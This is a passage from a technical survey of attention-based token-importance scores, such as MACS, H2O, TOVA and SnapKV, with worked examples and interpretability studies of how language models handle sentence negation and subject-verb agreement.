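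MACS combines the layers differently. It takes the largest weight that any head gives to token j in layer ℓ, raises it to a minimum level, and multiplies the results:

mⱼ(ℓ) = α · maxₕ aₙⱼ(ℓ, h) + (1 − α), and Cⱼ = mⱼ(1) · mⱼ(2) · … · mⱼ(L)

Lan and colleagues set α to 0.8, so no factor falls below 0.2. Without this floor, a single layer that gives a token almost no attention would nearly erase that token's score. Removing the floor lowered the test result from 0.601 to 0.546. Setting α to 0.2 or 0.5 gave 0.599 in both cases, so the floor's exact level hardly mattered. The full method also spreads attention to already generated tokens evenly over the input, but omitting this step changed the result by only 0.001.

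The 0.601 probably overstates how well MACS would do in ordinary use. For each question, the evaluation counted only the generation step at which the answer's tokens ranked highest, and nobody can identify that step without knowing the answer. The ranking also covered only the passage, so the start token could not outrank the answer's tokens. Rollout had the same advantages, though, so the gap between the two methods is still informative.

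The product favours steady attention over a single strong weight. In a 32-layer model, one token's largest weight might be 0.8 in one layer and 0.05 in the other 31, while another token's is 0.07 in every layer. Adding the layer maxima puts the first token ahead, by 2.35 to 2.24, but MACS puts the second ahead by a factor of about 2.3. If a model fetches the subject's number in just one layer, MACS can therefore rank the subject below a token that gets weak attention in every layer. *Speculative Prefill* instead favours single strong weights, because it takes the largest weight over all heads and layers before averaging over the reading positions.

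### Correcting for sinks and for the number of readers

An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention the last position of a prompt gives to the first token and to itself. They used short prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and averaged over all prompts, heads and layers.

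| Model | First token plus the last position itself |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 79.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2 | 67.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 63.9% |

Without correction, scores read from the last position will therefore go mostly to these two tokens. In the invented example, the start token and "cabinet" receive 64% of the attention, which is at the low end of this range.

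The simplest correction is to leave the first position out of the ranking. In the example, the order becomes "keys" (.91), "cabinet" (.59), "the" (.27), "to" (.17) and "The" (.11). This changes only the list of candidates, and a system that trims its cache should still store the first position.

Removing the sink and then rescaling each head's remaining weights to sum to 1 can change the ranking of tokens. In the example, it puts "cabinet" ahead of "keys", by 1.49 to 1.18. Head 3 spends 70% of its attention on the start token, so rescaling raises its weight for "cabinet" from .15 to .50, while head 4's weights barely change. Rescaling each head separately thus gives extra influence to the heads that attended least to the actual text. Rescaling after adding the heads doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every total by the same number.

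*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention to weight the tokens of a response during training. It keeps the first few tokens but resets each to the average weight and rescales the rest. In the example, resetting the start token gives it 17% of the total and puts it third, behind "keys" with 37% and "cabinet" with 24%. Keeping the start token makes sense for a training method, which needs a weight for every token, but a short list of important tokens shouldn't include it.

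Removing one position may not be enough. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) reports that in a model with an extra token added as a sink, attention concentrates on both that token and the first real one. Running a few unrelated texts through the model shows which positions always score highly.

The last position's attention to itself needs separate treatment because it brings in no information from other positions. To find which earlier tokens matter, one can leave the last position out of the ranking and always keep its token.

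The second bias affects scores that count all readers. Early tokens have more positions after them, so they collect more attention, as Oren and colleagues point out about H2O. Suppose that every position spreads its attention evenly over everything it can read, so that the weights contain no information about importance. Position i then gives each readable position 1/i, and the H2O score is

sⱼ = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

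With 1,000 tokens, the first scores about 7.49, the 501st about 0.69, and the last 0.001.

One remedy is to divide each token's total by its number of readers. *KVpop* (2026) does this for a score based on future attention, counting only the readers that come after a token has left a protected recent window. With even attention, the average is still 0.0075 for the first token and 0.001 for the last, because early readers have fewer positions to divide their attention among. Multiplying each weight by i before averaging removes the remaining bias, giving every token a score of exactly 1 in this case. This is one way to apply the normalisation that Abnar and Zuidema recommend for decoders, which accounts for how many positions each reader can see.

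*Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes A2SF, a method by Jo and Shin that gives older readings less weight by repeatedly multiplying past attention by a forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.99, 50 readings count as about 40, 500 as 99 and 1,000 as 100, so tokens of very different ages become comparable once they are a few hundred positions old. *KVpop* also describes an age penalty that lowers a token's score even if later positions keep attending to it. This penalty moves the selection back towards the suffix rule.

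*Compactor* drops the causal mask when computing scores. It divides the text into blocks and lets every position in a block attend to every other, so each token in a block receives attention from the same number of positions. The resulting weights differ from those the model uses to produce its output, so they are harder to interpret as an explanation of that output.

Reading from the final position or a fixed window avoids the problem more simply, because every token before the window has the same readers.

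### Cutting the ranking

A top-k cut keeps a fixed number of positions, which suits a memory limit or a reader inspecting a few words. A cut by share keeps the smallest set of positions whose scores add up to a chosen fraction p of the total, so it keeps fewer tokens when attention is more concentrated. In the example, a 70% share selects the start token and "keys" from the uncorrected sums, and "keys" and "cabinet" after the start token is removed. The correction has to come before the cut, because in Llama-3.1 a 75% cut on uncorrected sums could keep only the first and last tokens.

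Attention is uneven enough for either cut to discard most tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that in almost all layers of OPT models, over 95% of weights were below 1% of the largest weight at the same reading position. NVIDIA's *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* gives a rule of thumb that about 20% of tokens receive 80% of the attention. By that rule, keeping the tokens that account for 80% of attention would still leave about 2,000 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt, which is too many for a readable explanation.

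Zhan, Chen and Shang (2026) note in *ResKV* that when attention is spread out, many low-scoring tokens may together receive a substantial share of it. A top-k list doesn't show this, so it helps to report the share of attention that the selected tokens cover. The method in *ResKV* reserves places for a window of recent tokens and fills only the remaining places by score.

Before SnapKV discards tokens, it pools their scores by replacing each score with the largest in a small neighbourhood, usually five or seven positions wide. This way it also keeps tokens next to a high scorer. Li and colleagues give the example of a phone number, where selection without pooling may keep only the country code, and the model may then hallucinate the rest. They tested SnapKV on lists of lines that each paired a name with a five-digit number. With pooling, Mistral-7B retrieved the right number from inputs of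 up to about 16,000 tokens, and it did much worse without pooling. Averaging over the neighbourhood instead of taking the maximum made little difference.

Pooling fills places in a short list with the neighbours of high-scoring tokens. With a neighbourhood of three and the start token removed, "The", "keys" and "to" all score .91 in the example, so a list of three no longer includes "cabinet". Pooling before removing the start token also spreads that token's score to "The", which rises to 1.95 and ranks above "keys". For explaining an output, pooling is most useful when the relevant unit is longer than a token, as with names and numbers.

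The main published scores make these choices:

| Score | Reading positions | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOVA | newest position | mean | separate |
| SnapKV | last w positions of the prompt | separate | separate |
| H2O | all positions from j onwards | separate | separate |
| *Speculative Prefill* | tokens generated ahead, averaged | maximum | maximum |
| Attention rollout | final position, through all routes | mean | matrix product with identity |
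| MACS | newest position | maximum | product with a floor |

### Comparison with the suffix rule

The last three tokens, "to the cabinet", cover half of the attention outside the start token but leave out "keys", the plural subject that requires "are". The three highest-scoring tokens after removing the start token are "keys", "cabinet" and "the", which cover 86%. Selecting by score needs only one token to include the subject, while a suffix needs four. If a 500-word clause separated the subject from the verb, the suffix would have to grow by the length of the clause. Selecting by score would still need only one token, provided that head 4 kept attending to "keys".

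The tokens with the highest attention scores overlap a good deal with the most recent tokens, because attention favours recent tokens. When Oren and colleagues ran TOVA on 31 books with LLaMA-2-7B, 73–76% of the tokens it kept were recent, though the method reserves no places for them. The advantage of using the score rather than recency alone comes from the remaining quarter.

That advantage depends on three assumptions, one of which is that all heads matter equally. In the example, "keys" scores highest because of head 4, and it would do so by the same margin even if head 4 had no influence on the verb. Learning a weight for each head can relax this assumption, but it requires fitting the weights to data.

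The score also assumes that equal weights move equal amounts of content, although value vectors differ in size and direction. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer use a variant of H2O that takes size into account:

sⱼ = ‖vⱼ‖ · Σ aᵢⱼ, for i from j + 1 to n

Here ‖vⱼ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in vⱼ. Using it corrects only part of the problem, because a large vector can still point in a direction that doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are".

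Scores that add up attention weights assume that attention to a position is attention to the token at that position. In Li's order example, a score based on attention from the last position would be high for the relay positions that held the conclusion, rather than for the status field. H2O might also give the field a high score, because the positions that computed the conclusion had to attend to it, but it would do the same for any other token that they attended to equally and did not use.

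## Negation at the start of a sentence

A single negation word can reverse what should come next, no matter how much text comes in between. Each row below describes a minimal pair whose two versions differ in their opening.

| Opening | Shared continuation | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| It is indeed / It is not | true that the shop opens on Sundays. If you go there on a Sunday, you will find it | open / closed |
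| Always / Never | leave the gate open at night. At ten in the evening, the gate should be | open / closed |
| The / No | managers that respected the guard have had | some / any |

The last row adapts an example from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), which tests models on words like "any" that normally need a negation before them.

If the suffix rule cuts off the opening and the model runs again on the rest, both inputs of a pair become identical. Identical inputs give identical logits, so the model chooses the wrong word for at least one of them, and its accuracy over such pairs cannot exceed 50%. If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, a suffix needs 21 tokens to include "not" in the first pair, 18 to include "Never" and 8 to include "No". A reader cannot tell from the shortened text that anything is missing. For example,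 "Leave the gate open at night" is a complete instruction without its negation, but it has the opposite meaning.

A rule that always keeps negation words would help, but it would not identify which ones matter. In "The managers that respected no guard have had any luck", "no" is closer to "any" than in the correct sentence, but the sentence is ungrammatical because "no" applies only to the guard. A sentence that opens with "not" can also make a positive main statement. In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", an example from *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), she did feel betrayed.

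A negation's scope is the part of the sentence it applies to, and models have trouble identifying it. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) showed two models ten worked examples and asked for the last word in the scope of a marked negation. GPT-J was right in 24.5% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 32.6%. Both did much better when they could copy out the whole scope (56.9% and 76.0%), so the answer format caused part of the difficulty.

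### How often models follow a negation

A selection method should find the tokens that a model's output depends on, which may differ from the tokens it ought to depend on. If a model ignores "not", a low score for "not" is correct.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks to make 105,048 pairs, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". The table shows how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

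| Model | Same answer repeated |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% |

The Llama and OLMo figures cover only the four text benchmarks, while the figures for the other models also include two sets of questions about images. When models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Models may have repeated some answers because they treated the "not" as a mistake, rather than because they failed to process it, since "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question with countless correct answers.

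Zhou and colleagues used more natural prompts in their work on negation. A typical one is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the model passes if it gives "dog" a higher logit than "frog". The matching positive prompt replaces "not" with "indeed", which keeps the sentence the same length. Six open base models answered 92 to 97% of the positive prompts correctly, but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. However, replacing "indeed" with "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction in 95 to 98% of pairs. The word therefore had an effect in nearly every prompt, but often one too small to change which answer had the higher logit. Judging the word's importance by the final answer alone would miss about half of these cases.

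### The route from "not" to the answer

Yoon and colleagues traced how the negation reaches the position where the model forms its answer. They studied four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, and used only cases where the model had given a suitable new answer. For the question about Spain, they grouped the tokens into the negation word, the category words ("the capital of"), the answer-bearing word ("Spain"), the final token of the prompt, and the remaining tokens.

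For each layer they computed what a group of tokens G contributes to a reading position t through attention:

c = Σₕ Wₕ Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ, summed over the heads h and the positions j in G

The matrix Wₕ converts a head's output into an update to the residual stream. The researchers subtracted this contribution from one run and added the corresponding one from the paired prompt. Unlike attention knockout, this patch leaves the contributions of all other positions in that layer unchanged.

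They patched four neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far this moved the model's preference between the two answers, such as "Madrid" and "Paris", towards its value in the other prompt. An effect of 100% would mean that patching changed the preference as much as adding or removing the negation. The largest effects over 1,540 pairs were as follows, with layers numbered from zero.

| Path | Layers | Effect |
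|---|---|---|
| Negation word to category words | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| Category words to final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Remaining tokens to final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Answer-bearing words to final position | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| Negation word directly to final position | – | 1.3% |

The percentages come from separate interventions, so they should not be added. A window of four layers could also miss a direct effect spread thinly over many layers. But the same limitation applies to every path, and the path into the category words had more than ten times the effect of the direct path.

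The negation affects words such as "the capital of" in early layers, and those words affect the final position in later layers. This order suggests that the negation reaches the final position through those words. Yoon and colleagues caution that their results do not establish a single chain, because they patched each step separately and the paths may interact.

Other experiments support the early step. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the vector at the negated word, such as "amphibian", whether the prompt contained "not" or "indeed". Its accuracy was nearly perfect by layer 4 in the two models they examined closely, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) found that classifiers detect "not" more accurately from the vectors of words inside its scope than from those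 of words outside it, although the size of the difference varied between models. These results show that information about the negation is available at the later words, and the patching adds evidence that the model uses it.

This route is a problem for scores such as TOVA and MACS, which use attention from the newest position. They credit the words that have taken up the negation and pass it on, so they can rank "capital" high and "not" low, even though removing "not" would change the answer. Neither study ranked tokens by attention, so it is unclear how often this happens.

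The final position could also give "not" a large weight despite the 1.3%, since a large weight can have little effect. In that case "not" would rank high, but the ranking would be right only by luck, because it would reflect a step that has little effect.

H2O and attention rollout are more likely to identify "not" as important, because they also count the attention it receives from "the", "capital" and "of". However, they still assign importance to words that the model attended to but that did not affect its output.

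Whether ranking "not" low does harm depends on what the ranking is used for. An explanation of the answer that omits "not" is wrong, but a system that evicts the word's stored state may lose little if later positions already encode the negation, as they encoded the order status in Li's experiment.

### What arrives at the final position

The negation could reach the final position as a specific alternative answer, such as "Paris", or as a general signal that the answer needs to change. To find out which, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the final position's vector in each original prompt from its vector in the negated prompt. The differences were similar even for questions with different answers, which suggests a general signal. At layer 22 of Gemma 3-12B, their average cosine similarity to the mean difference was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction.

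The researchers then subtracted the mean difference from only the final position's vector in negated prompts, testing one layer at a time. At the best layer, this restored the original answer in 48.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the intervention.

The result was less clear in other models. At the layers chosen for a closer comparison, the share of original answers rose from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3-4B and from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B, but it stayed at about 20% in Llama 3.1-8B. The choice of layer may explain part of Llama's result, because the comparison used layer 24, while the effect of removing the direction peaked at layer 13.

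Once the final position's vector carries the negation, heads in later layers can respond to it without attending to "not". They compute their queries from that vector, so the negation can change which words they attend to.

### Comparing attention between paired prompts

One such head is head 13 in layer 31 of Gemma 3-12B. In prompts without negation, it gives 36.3% of its attention at the final position to answer-bearing words like "Spain", and its output supports the original answer. In the negated versions that the model handles correctly, this share falls to 8.6%.

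Judging by the lower figure alone, "Spain" seems to matter little to this head, and there is no sign that "not" matters. The 28-point drop shows that the negation changed what the head attends to. Comparing attention between paired prompts can therefore reveal an effect that is not visible from the attention in a single prompt.

There is also evidence that such changes affect the answer. The path from the answer-bearing words to the final position had an effect of 15.6%. When Yoon and colleagues patched attention weights and value vectors separately, most of this effect came from the weights. They also ranked heads by how much their attention changed under negation and restored the outputs of the top five to their values from the original prompt. For comparison, they did the same with the 256 neurons (single units of an MLP) that seemed to contribute most to the new answer.

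| Restored to its value without negation | Effect |
|---|---|
| What head 13 in layer 31 copies from answer-bearing words | 0.8% |
| Five heads with large attention changes | 21.4% |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 2.1% |
| 256 selected neurons | 24.7% |
| The five selected heads and 256 neurons together | 35.2% |

The selected heads had ten times the effect of random ones, so a change in attention was a good guide to which heads to test. The advantage was smaller in Gemma 3-4B, at 29.5% for the selected heads against 12.0% for random ones.

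But the size of the change in attention is a poor measure of its effect. Head 13's attention to the answer-bearing words fell by 28 points, but restoring what it copies from them moved the preference by less than 1%. The 21.4% for the five heads also includes what they copied from all other tokens, so it cannot all be due to reduced attention to words like "Spain".

When Gemma failed and repeated its original answer, head 13's attention to the answer-bearing words still fell, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Yoon and colleagues tested whether the model fails because its attention changes too little. In 606 failures, they removed everything that the five heads with the largest decreases copied from those words, and the model still repeated its answer in 94.9% of cases. Doubling the changes in selected MLP neurons reduced repetition to 58.6%, and combining the two interventions reduced it only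 slightly further, to 57.6%. Most of what could be corrected in these failures therefore lay in the MLPs, and attention weights do not measure MLP activity.

Paired comparisons need some care. When the weight on "Spain" falls, weight must rise elsewhere, possibly on a word that plays no part in the negation. Adding "not" also gives every head one more position to attend to. Zhou and colleagues avoid this second problem by using "indeed" in the positive prompt.

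The comparison also requires a second run, and the outputs of the two runs already show the total effect of "not". Attention differences are more useful for finding the layers and heads through which the word acts.

### Heads that work against the negation

In the amphibian prompts, information about "not" first moves to the word it negates. Attention heads in the middle layers, around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, then pass the combined meaning to the final position. When Zhou and colleagues let these heads attend only to the first token and their own position, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply.

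The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the heads' outputs directly into scores for vocabulary words, to see what the heads pass on. For "not gas" the outputs favoured "solid", and for "not in Asia" they favoured "America". If the heads read this information at the negated word, as evidence from the early layers suggests, they attend to "gas" but copy something close to "solid". A list of high-attention tokens would then include "gas", and a reader could easily mistake what that position contributed.

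For over 80% of prompts, a language model judged that the ten most favoured words in at least one layer included words related to the negated meaning. The test was easy to pass, since nine layers with ten words each gave 90 chances of a match. By the same method, the outputs suppressed words related to the original phrase, such as "Europeans" for "not Europe", in over 30% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that building a negated meaning plays a larger part than suppressing the original one.

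Attention in later layers often promotes the answer that would be right without "not". The researchers disabled this attention by letting the final position attend only to the first token and itself in all heads from a chosen layer onwards.

| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
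| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they reported results on. Still, accuracy improved in all six models, by 8 to 21 points. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention cannot be the only cause of failure. Yoon and colleagues attribute failures more to a correction that is too weak to overcome a confident answer, and both problems may occur in the same model.

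Attention weights are never negative, so a score that sums them over layers doesn't distinguish a middle-layer head that favours "dog" from a late head that favours "frog". Both heads raise the scores of the words they attend to. A high score may therefore belong to a word that pushed the model towards the answer it didn't give.

Evidence from GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller model, is harder to interpret. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) located the most influential heads in layers 4 to 6. By their measure, disabling these heads weakened the response to negation on their own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside test set. They intervened only at the last token of each prompt, so their results cannot show whether earlier words had relayed the negation.

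### Position and distance

The detailed evidence comes from short prompts, most of which put the negation mid-sentence. "Not" is the third word of "What is not the capital of Spain?", and in the amphibian prompts it comes just before the phrase it negates. One of the six benchmarks that Yoon and colleagues used puts it at the end, as in "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". The word was no more effective there, despite being close to the answer. Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer in 13.5% of these cases, compared with 43.3% for ordinary factual questions, although the two sets differ in more than the position of "not".

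Few studies examine negation at the start of a sentence or vary its distance from the word it affects. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) ran the closest causal test in *CausalGym*, using pairs such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" and "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". "Any" should follow the first and "some" the second. For each layer and part of the sentence, they searched for a single direction in the residual stream that changes the prediction when its value is replaced with the value from the other sentence. They found that in pythia-1b the information moves in several steps, which agrees with the relay in the later studies. The test covers only a short distance, since the clause after "athlete" has four words.

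An older paper, *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (Jumelet and Hupkes, 2018), did find an effect of distance in an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and carries everything forward in a running state. The LSTM's preference for "any" and similar words after a negation became less distinct as they got farther from the negation. That result does not transfer directly to transformers, where any later position can attend to the negation itself. Long distances were also rare in the data, where 47.2% of the sentences had the two words only two positions apart.

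In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested much longer distances. They gave nine open models an instruction of the form "do not mention X", added up to 1,024 tokens of other text and measured the probability of X. The instruction often made X more likely, especially when the added text was about the same topic. But the comparison prompt left out the whole instruction, including X, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of "not" from the effect of mentioning X. Comparing "do not mention X" with "do mention X" at each distance would separate them.

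Negation sometimes also has to act across sentences. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that, when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models check whether both describe the same event and then compare whether each affirms or denies it. This account is high-level and leaves open how far apart the sentences can be.

Any test of a negation's position has to control for its wording. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions that expressed the same negation in different ways, such as "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that". Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same logical meaning. This may be partly because "Is it not correct that" sounds like an invitation to agree.

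*Symbolic Informalization* (2026), a work on turning formal mathematics into ordinary language, gives rules that rewrite "It is not the case that 91 is prime" as "91 is not prime". This moves the negation while changing little else. An experimenter could follow each version with the same filler and the same question, replace "not" with "indeed", and measure how the effect of the replacement on the output changes with position and distance. Recording the attention on "not" in the same runs would show whether its attention rank changes with that effect.

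## Verbs that agree with a distant subject

A present-tense English verb has to match its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The subject is often not the noun nearest the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is "keys", so the next word should be "are", even though "cabinet" is closer and would take "is" on its own. Researchers call a noun like "cabinet" a distractor.

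### What a suffix loses

The phrase "The guards that liked the doctor that hired the pilot" should continue with "are". If each word counts as one token, suffixes of different lengths leave the following.

| Tokens kept | Remaining text | Verb that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the pilot | is |
| 6 | the doctor that hired the pilot | is |
| 9 | guards that liked the doctor that hired the pilot | are |

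The six-token suffix is a well-formed phrase with its own subject, so nothing in it shows that the real subject is missing. Each additional clause like "that hired the pilot" adds four tokens. With n such clauses, the suffix has to be 4n + 1 tokens long to include "guards", and English grammar sets no limit on n. *Under the Hood* (2018), an early study of agreement in language models, likewise notes that any number of tokens can separate a subject from its verb, often including plural nouns when the subject is singular, or singular nouns when it is plural.

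Cutting off a subject removes a clue, as cutting off a negation does, but it can also leave a false clue, because a noun nearer the verb now looks like the subject. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun is still right whenever that noun is singular or plural like the subject, so its average accuracy can look high.

Models go through a stage like this during training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small Pythia models, with ten training runs for each size. At first the models preferred the more common verb form, such as "is" over "are", whatever the subject. Between roughly steps 128 and 512, they started to match the verb to the preceding noun, so when the distractor was plural, they became much better with plural subjects and much worse with singular ones. Accuracy improved in all conditions only after that. The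 average over all conditions hid the middle stage because it mixed the gains with the losses.

### Agreement attraction

Fully trained models still make some of these errors, and so do people. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes a classic experiment in which speakers who had to continue "the key to the cabinets" often said "are" instead of "is", an error psycholinguists call agreement attraction.

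Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested whether a noun closer to the verb than its subject makes the wrong verb form more probable in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters. They used sentences such as "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed" and measured the surprisal of the verb, which is −log₂ of its probability. Changing "poster" to "posters" lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb "were" by 2.4 bits, making it about five times as probable. The right verb usually remained much more probable, but the difference in surprisal shrank from 7.2 bits to 4.9, or from odds of about 150 to 1 to about 30 to 1. When the subject was plural and the nearer noun singular, the surprisal of the wrong verb fell by only about 0.4 bits.

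A distractor can mislead people even when it is farther from the verb than the subject is. After "the marines that the officer", the next verb should agree with "officer", yet readers are still more tolerant of a plural verb there. The eleven models gave differing results on such sentences, and none reproduced the human pattern. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), which builds test sentences by stacking phrases like "near the doctors", notes that both people and models generally make more errors as distractors are added.

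A score should reflect what the model does, as with a negation that the model ignores. If "cabinet" leads the model to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", then "cabinet" should get a high score.

### The agreement circuit in pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a model gets agreement right. They looked for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce most of the behaviour, in pythia-1b. They used 400 minimal pairs to find it and 192 others to test it. After ranking neurons by an estimate of their effect and adding a few by hand, they had 21 candidates, from which they removed three that made little difference. The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head, and works in three steps:

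1. At the subject, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words.
2. Head 7 in layer 13 copies the number information to the final position.
3. At the final position, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the scores of the verb forms. Three favour the correct form and five oppose it.

Replacing the whole circuit's activations with their averages lowered the logit difference from 3.48 to 0.76, and swapping in those from the other sentence took it to −2.29. With the earlier formulas for necessity and sufficiency, this gives

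necessity = (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78% and sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

| Components | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The head alone | 67% | 68% |
| One dimension of the head's output | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −5% | −3% |
| The head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| The head and all neurons at the same stages | 83% | 88% |

The last row includes about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit but adds only five points to each measure. The head's output is a vector of 256 numbers, but nearly all of its effect on agreement comes from a single direction. Replacing the rest of the output slightly strengthened agreement.

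The circuit also works on sentences that weren't used to find it. On two kinds of relative clause, necessity was 86% and 76%, and sufficiency was 89% and 80%. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, necessity was 73% and sufficiency was 82%. The circuit failed mainly when an adverb was added before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where sufficiency fell to 42%. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons in the third step work only directly after a noun. They also stress that they used judgement in choosing the circuit and that it isn't the model's complete mechanism.

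The first step treats singular nouns much like words that aren't nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal vector into features that are easier to interpret. Almost all the number features they found in the models' initial token vectors marked the plural, which suggests that the singular is the default. This could help explain why attraction is stronger with a plural distractor, since "posters" would add a signal that a singular subject does little to cancel.

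The most important head in this circuit did not hold that position throughout training. Yao and colleagues scored each head at several points in training, using the lower of its necessity and sufficiency as its score.

| Training step | Layer 13, head 7 | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | under 4% | 49% | 31% |
| 8,000 | 22% | 43% | 18% |
| 18,000 | 41% | 25% | 15% |
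| 50,000 | 55% | 9% | 14% |
| 143,000 | 67% | 4% | 14% |

The model's behaviour changed far less. It got both sentences right in 99.0% of pairs at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, and the remaining errors involved distractors of the opposite number. The leading head changed in six of ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m. A list of important heads therefore needs rechecking after further training, even if the model's answers look the same.

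### Dilution across heads

One of pythia-1b's 128 attention heads carries most of the agreement signal, but a cumulative score counts all the heads equally. Suppose that at the last token of "The keys to the cabinet", the agreement head gives "keys" a weight of .80 and "cabinet" .04, while each of the other 127 heads gives "keys" .03 and "cabinet" .15. The cumulative score would then rank "cabinet" above "keys", although the verb agrees with "keys".

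| | keys | cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement head | .80 | .04 |
| Each of the other 127 heads | .03 | .15 |
| Sum over all heads | 4.61 | 19.09 |
| Maximum over all heads | .80 | .15 |
| Sum weighted by measured effect | .54 | .07 |

The sum ranks the wrong noun higher by a factor of four. The agreement head gives "keys" .76 more weight than "cabinet", but every other head gives "cabinet" .12 more than "keys", so seven of the others are enough to outweigh it. The sum ranked "keys" higher in the earlier four-head example only because there were too few other heads to offset the agreement head.

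Taking the maximum over heads ranks "keys" first here, but a single head with .90 of its attention on its own position would rank "cabinet" first instead. Excluding the last position from the ranking prevents this. However, in "The keys to the cabinet often", a head that always attends to the preceding word would still put "cabinet" first.

The bottom row of the table weights each head by how much it affects agreement. It uses the scores that Yao and colleagues measured at the end of training: .67 for the leading head and a total of .27 for the next four, with all others set to zero. The scores are then

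keys: .67 × .80 + .27 × .03 ≈ .54
cabinet: .67 × .04 + .27 × .15 ≈ .07

Setting the small effects to zero matters because the two nouns would tie if measurement noise gave each of the other 127 heads a weight of just .033.

Measuring these effects requires minimal pairs and at least one patched run per head, and by then the experimenter already knows that the subject matters. The effort is worthwhile if the same head weights can be reused on new sentences, as weights learned from data can. The results on relative clauses and Wikipedia sentences suggest that such reuse is possible within one model, although the adverb result shows a limit.

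Other models may also spread the work over more heads. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, selected 12 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads for simple prompts such as "Alice", where the next word is "walks" or "walk", and 125 for prompts that combined several complications. These counts are rough, because with plural subjects the selected heads chose the right form only 53% of the time, against 88% for the full model. Africa also warns that the search may have missed heads that work only in combination.

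### The word after the subject

Even in the agreement head, the final position gets only some of its information directly from the subject. Yao and colleagues swapped only what this head reads from one position at a time. By their measure, the subject scored .380, the preposition after it .184, and the distractor .016. A preposition such as "near" has no number, so it must have picked up the subject's number in an earlier layer. The preposition's score rose from .009 at step 8,000, long after the model had learned agreement.

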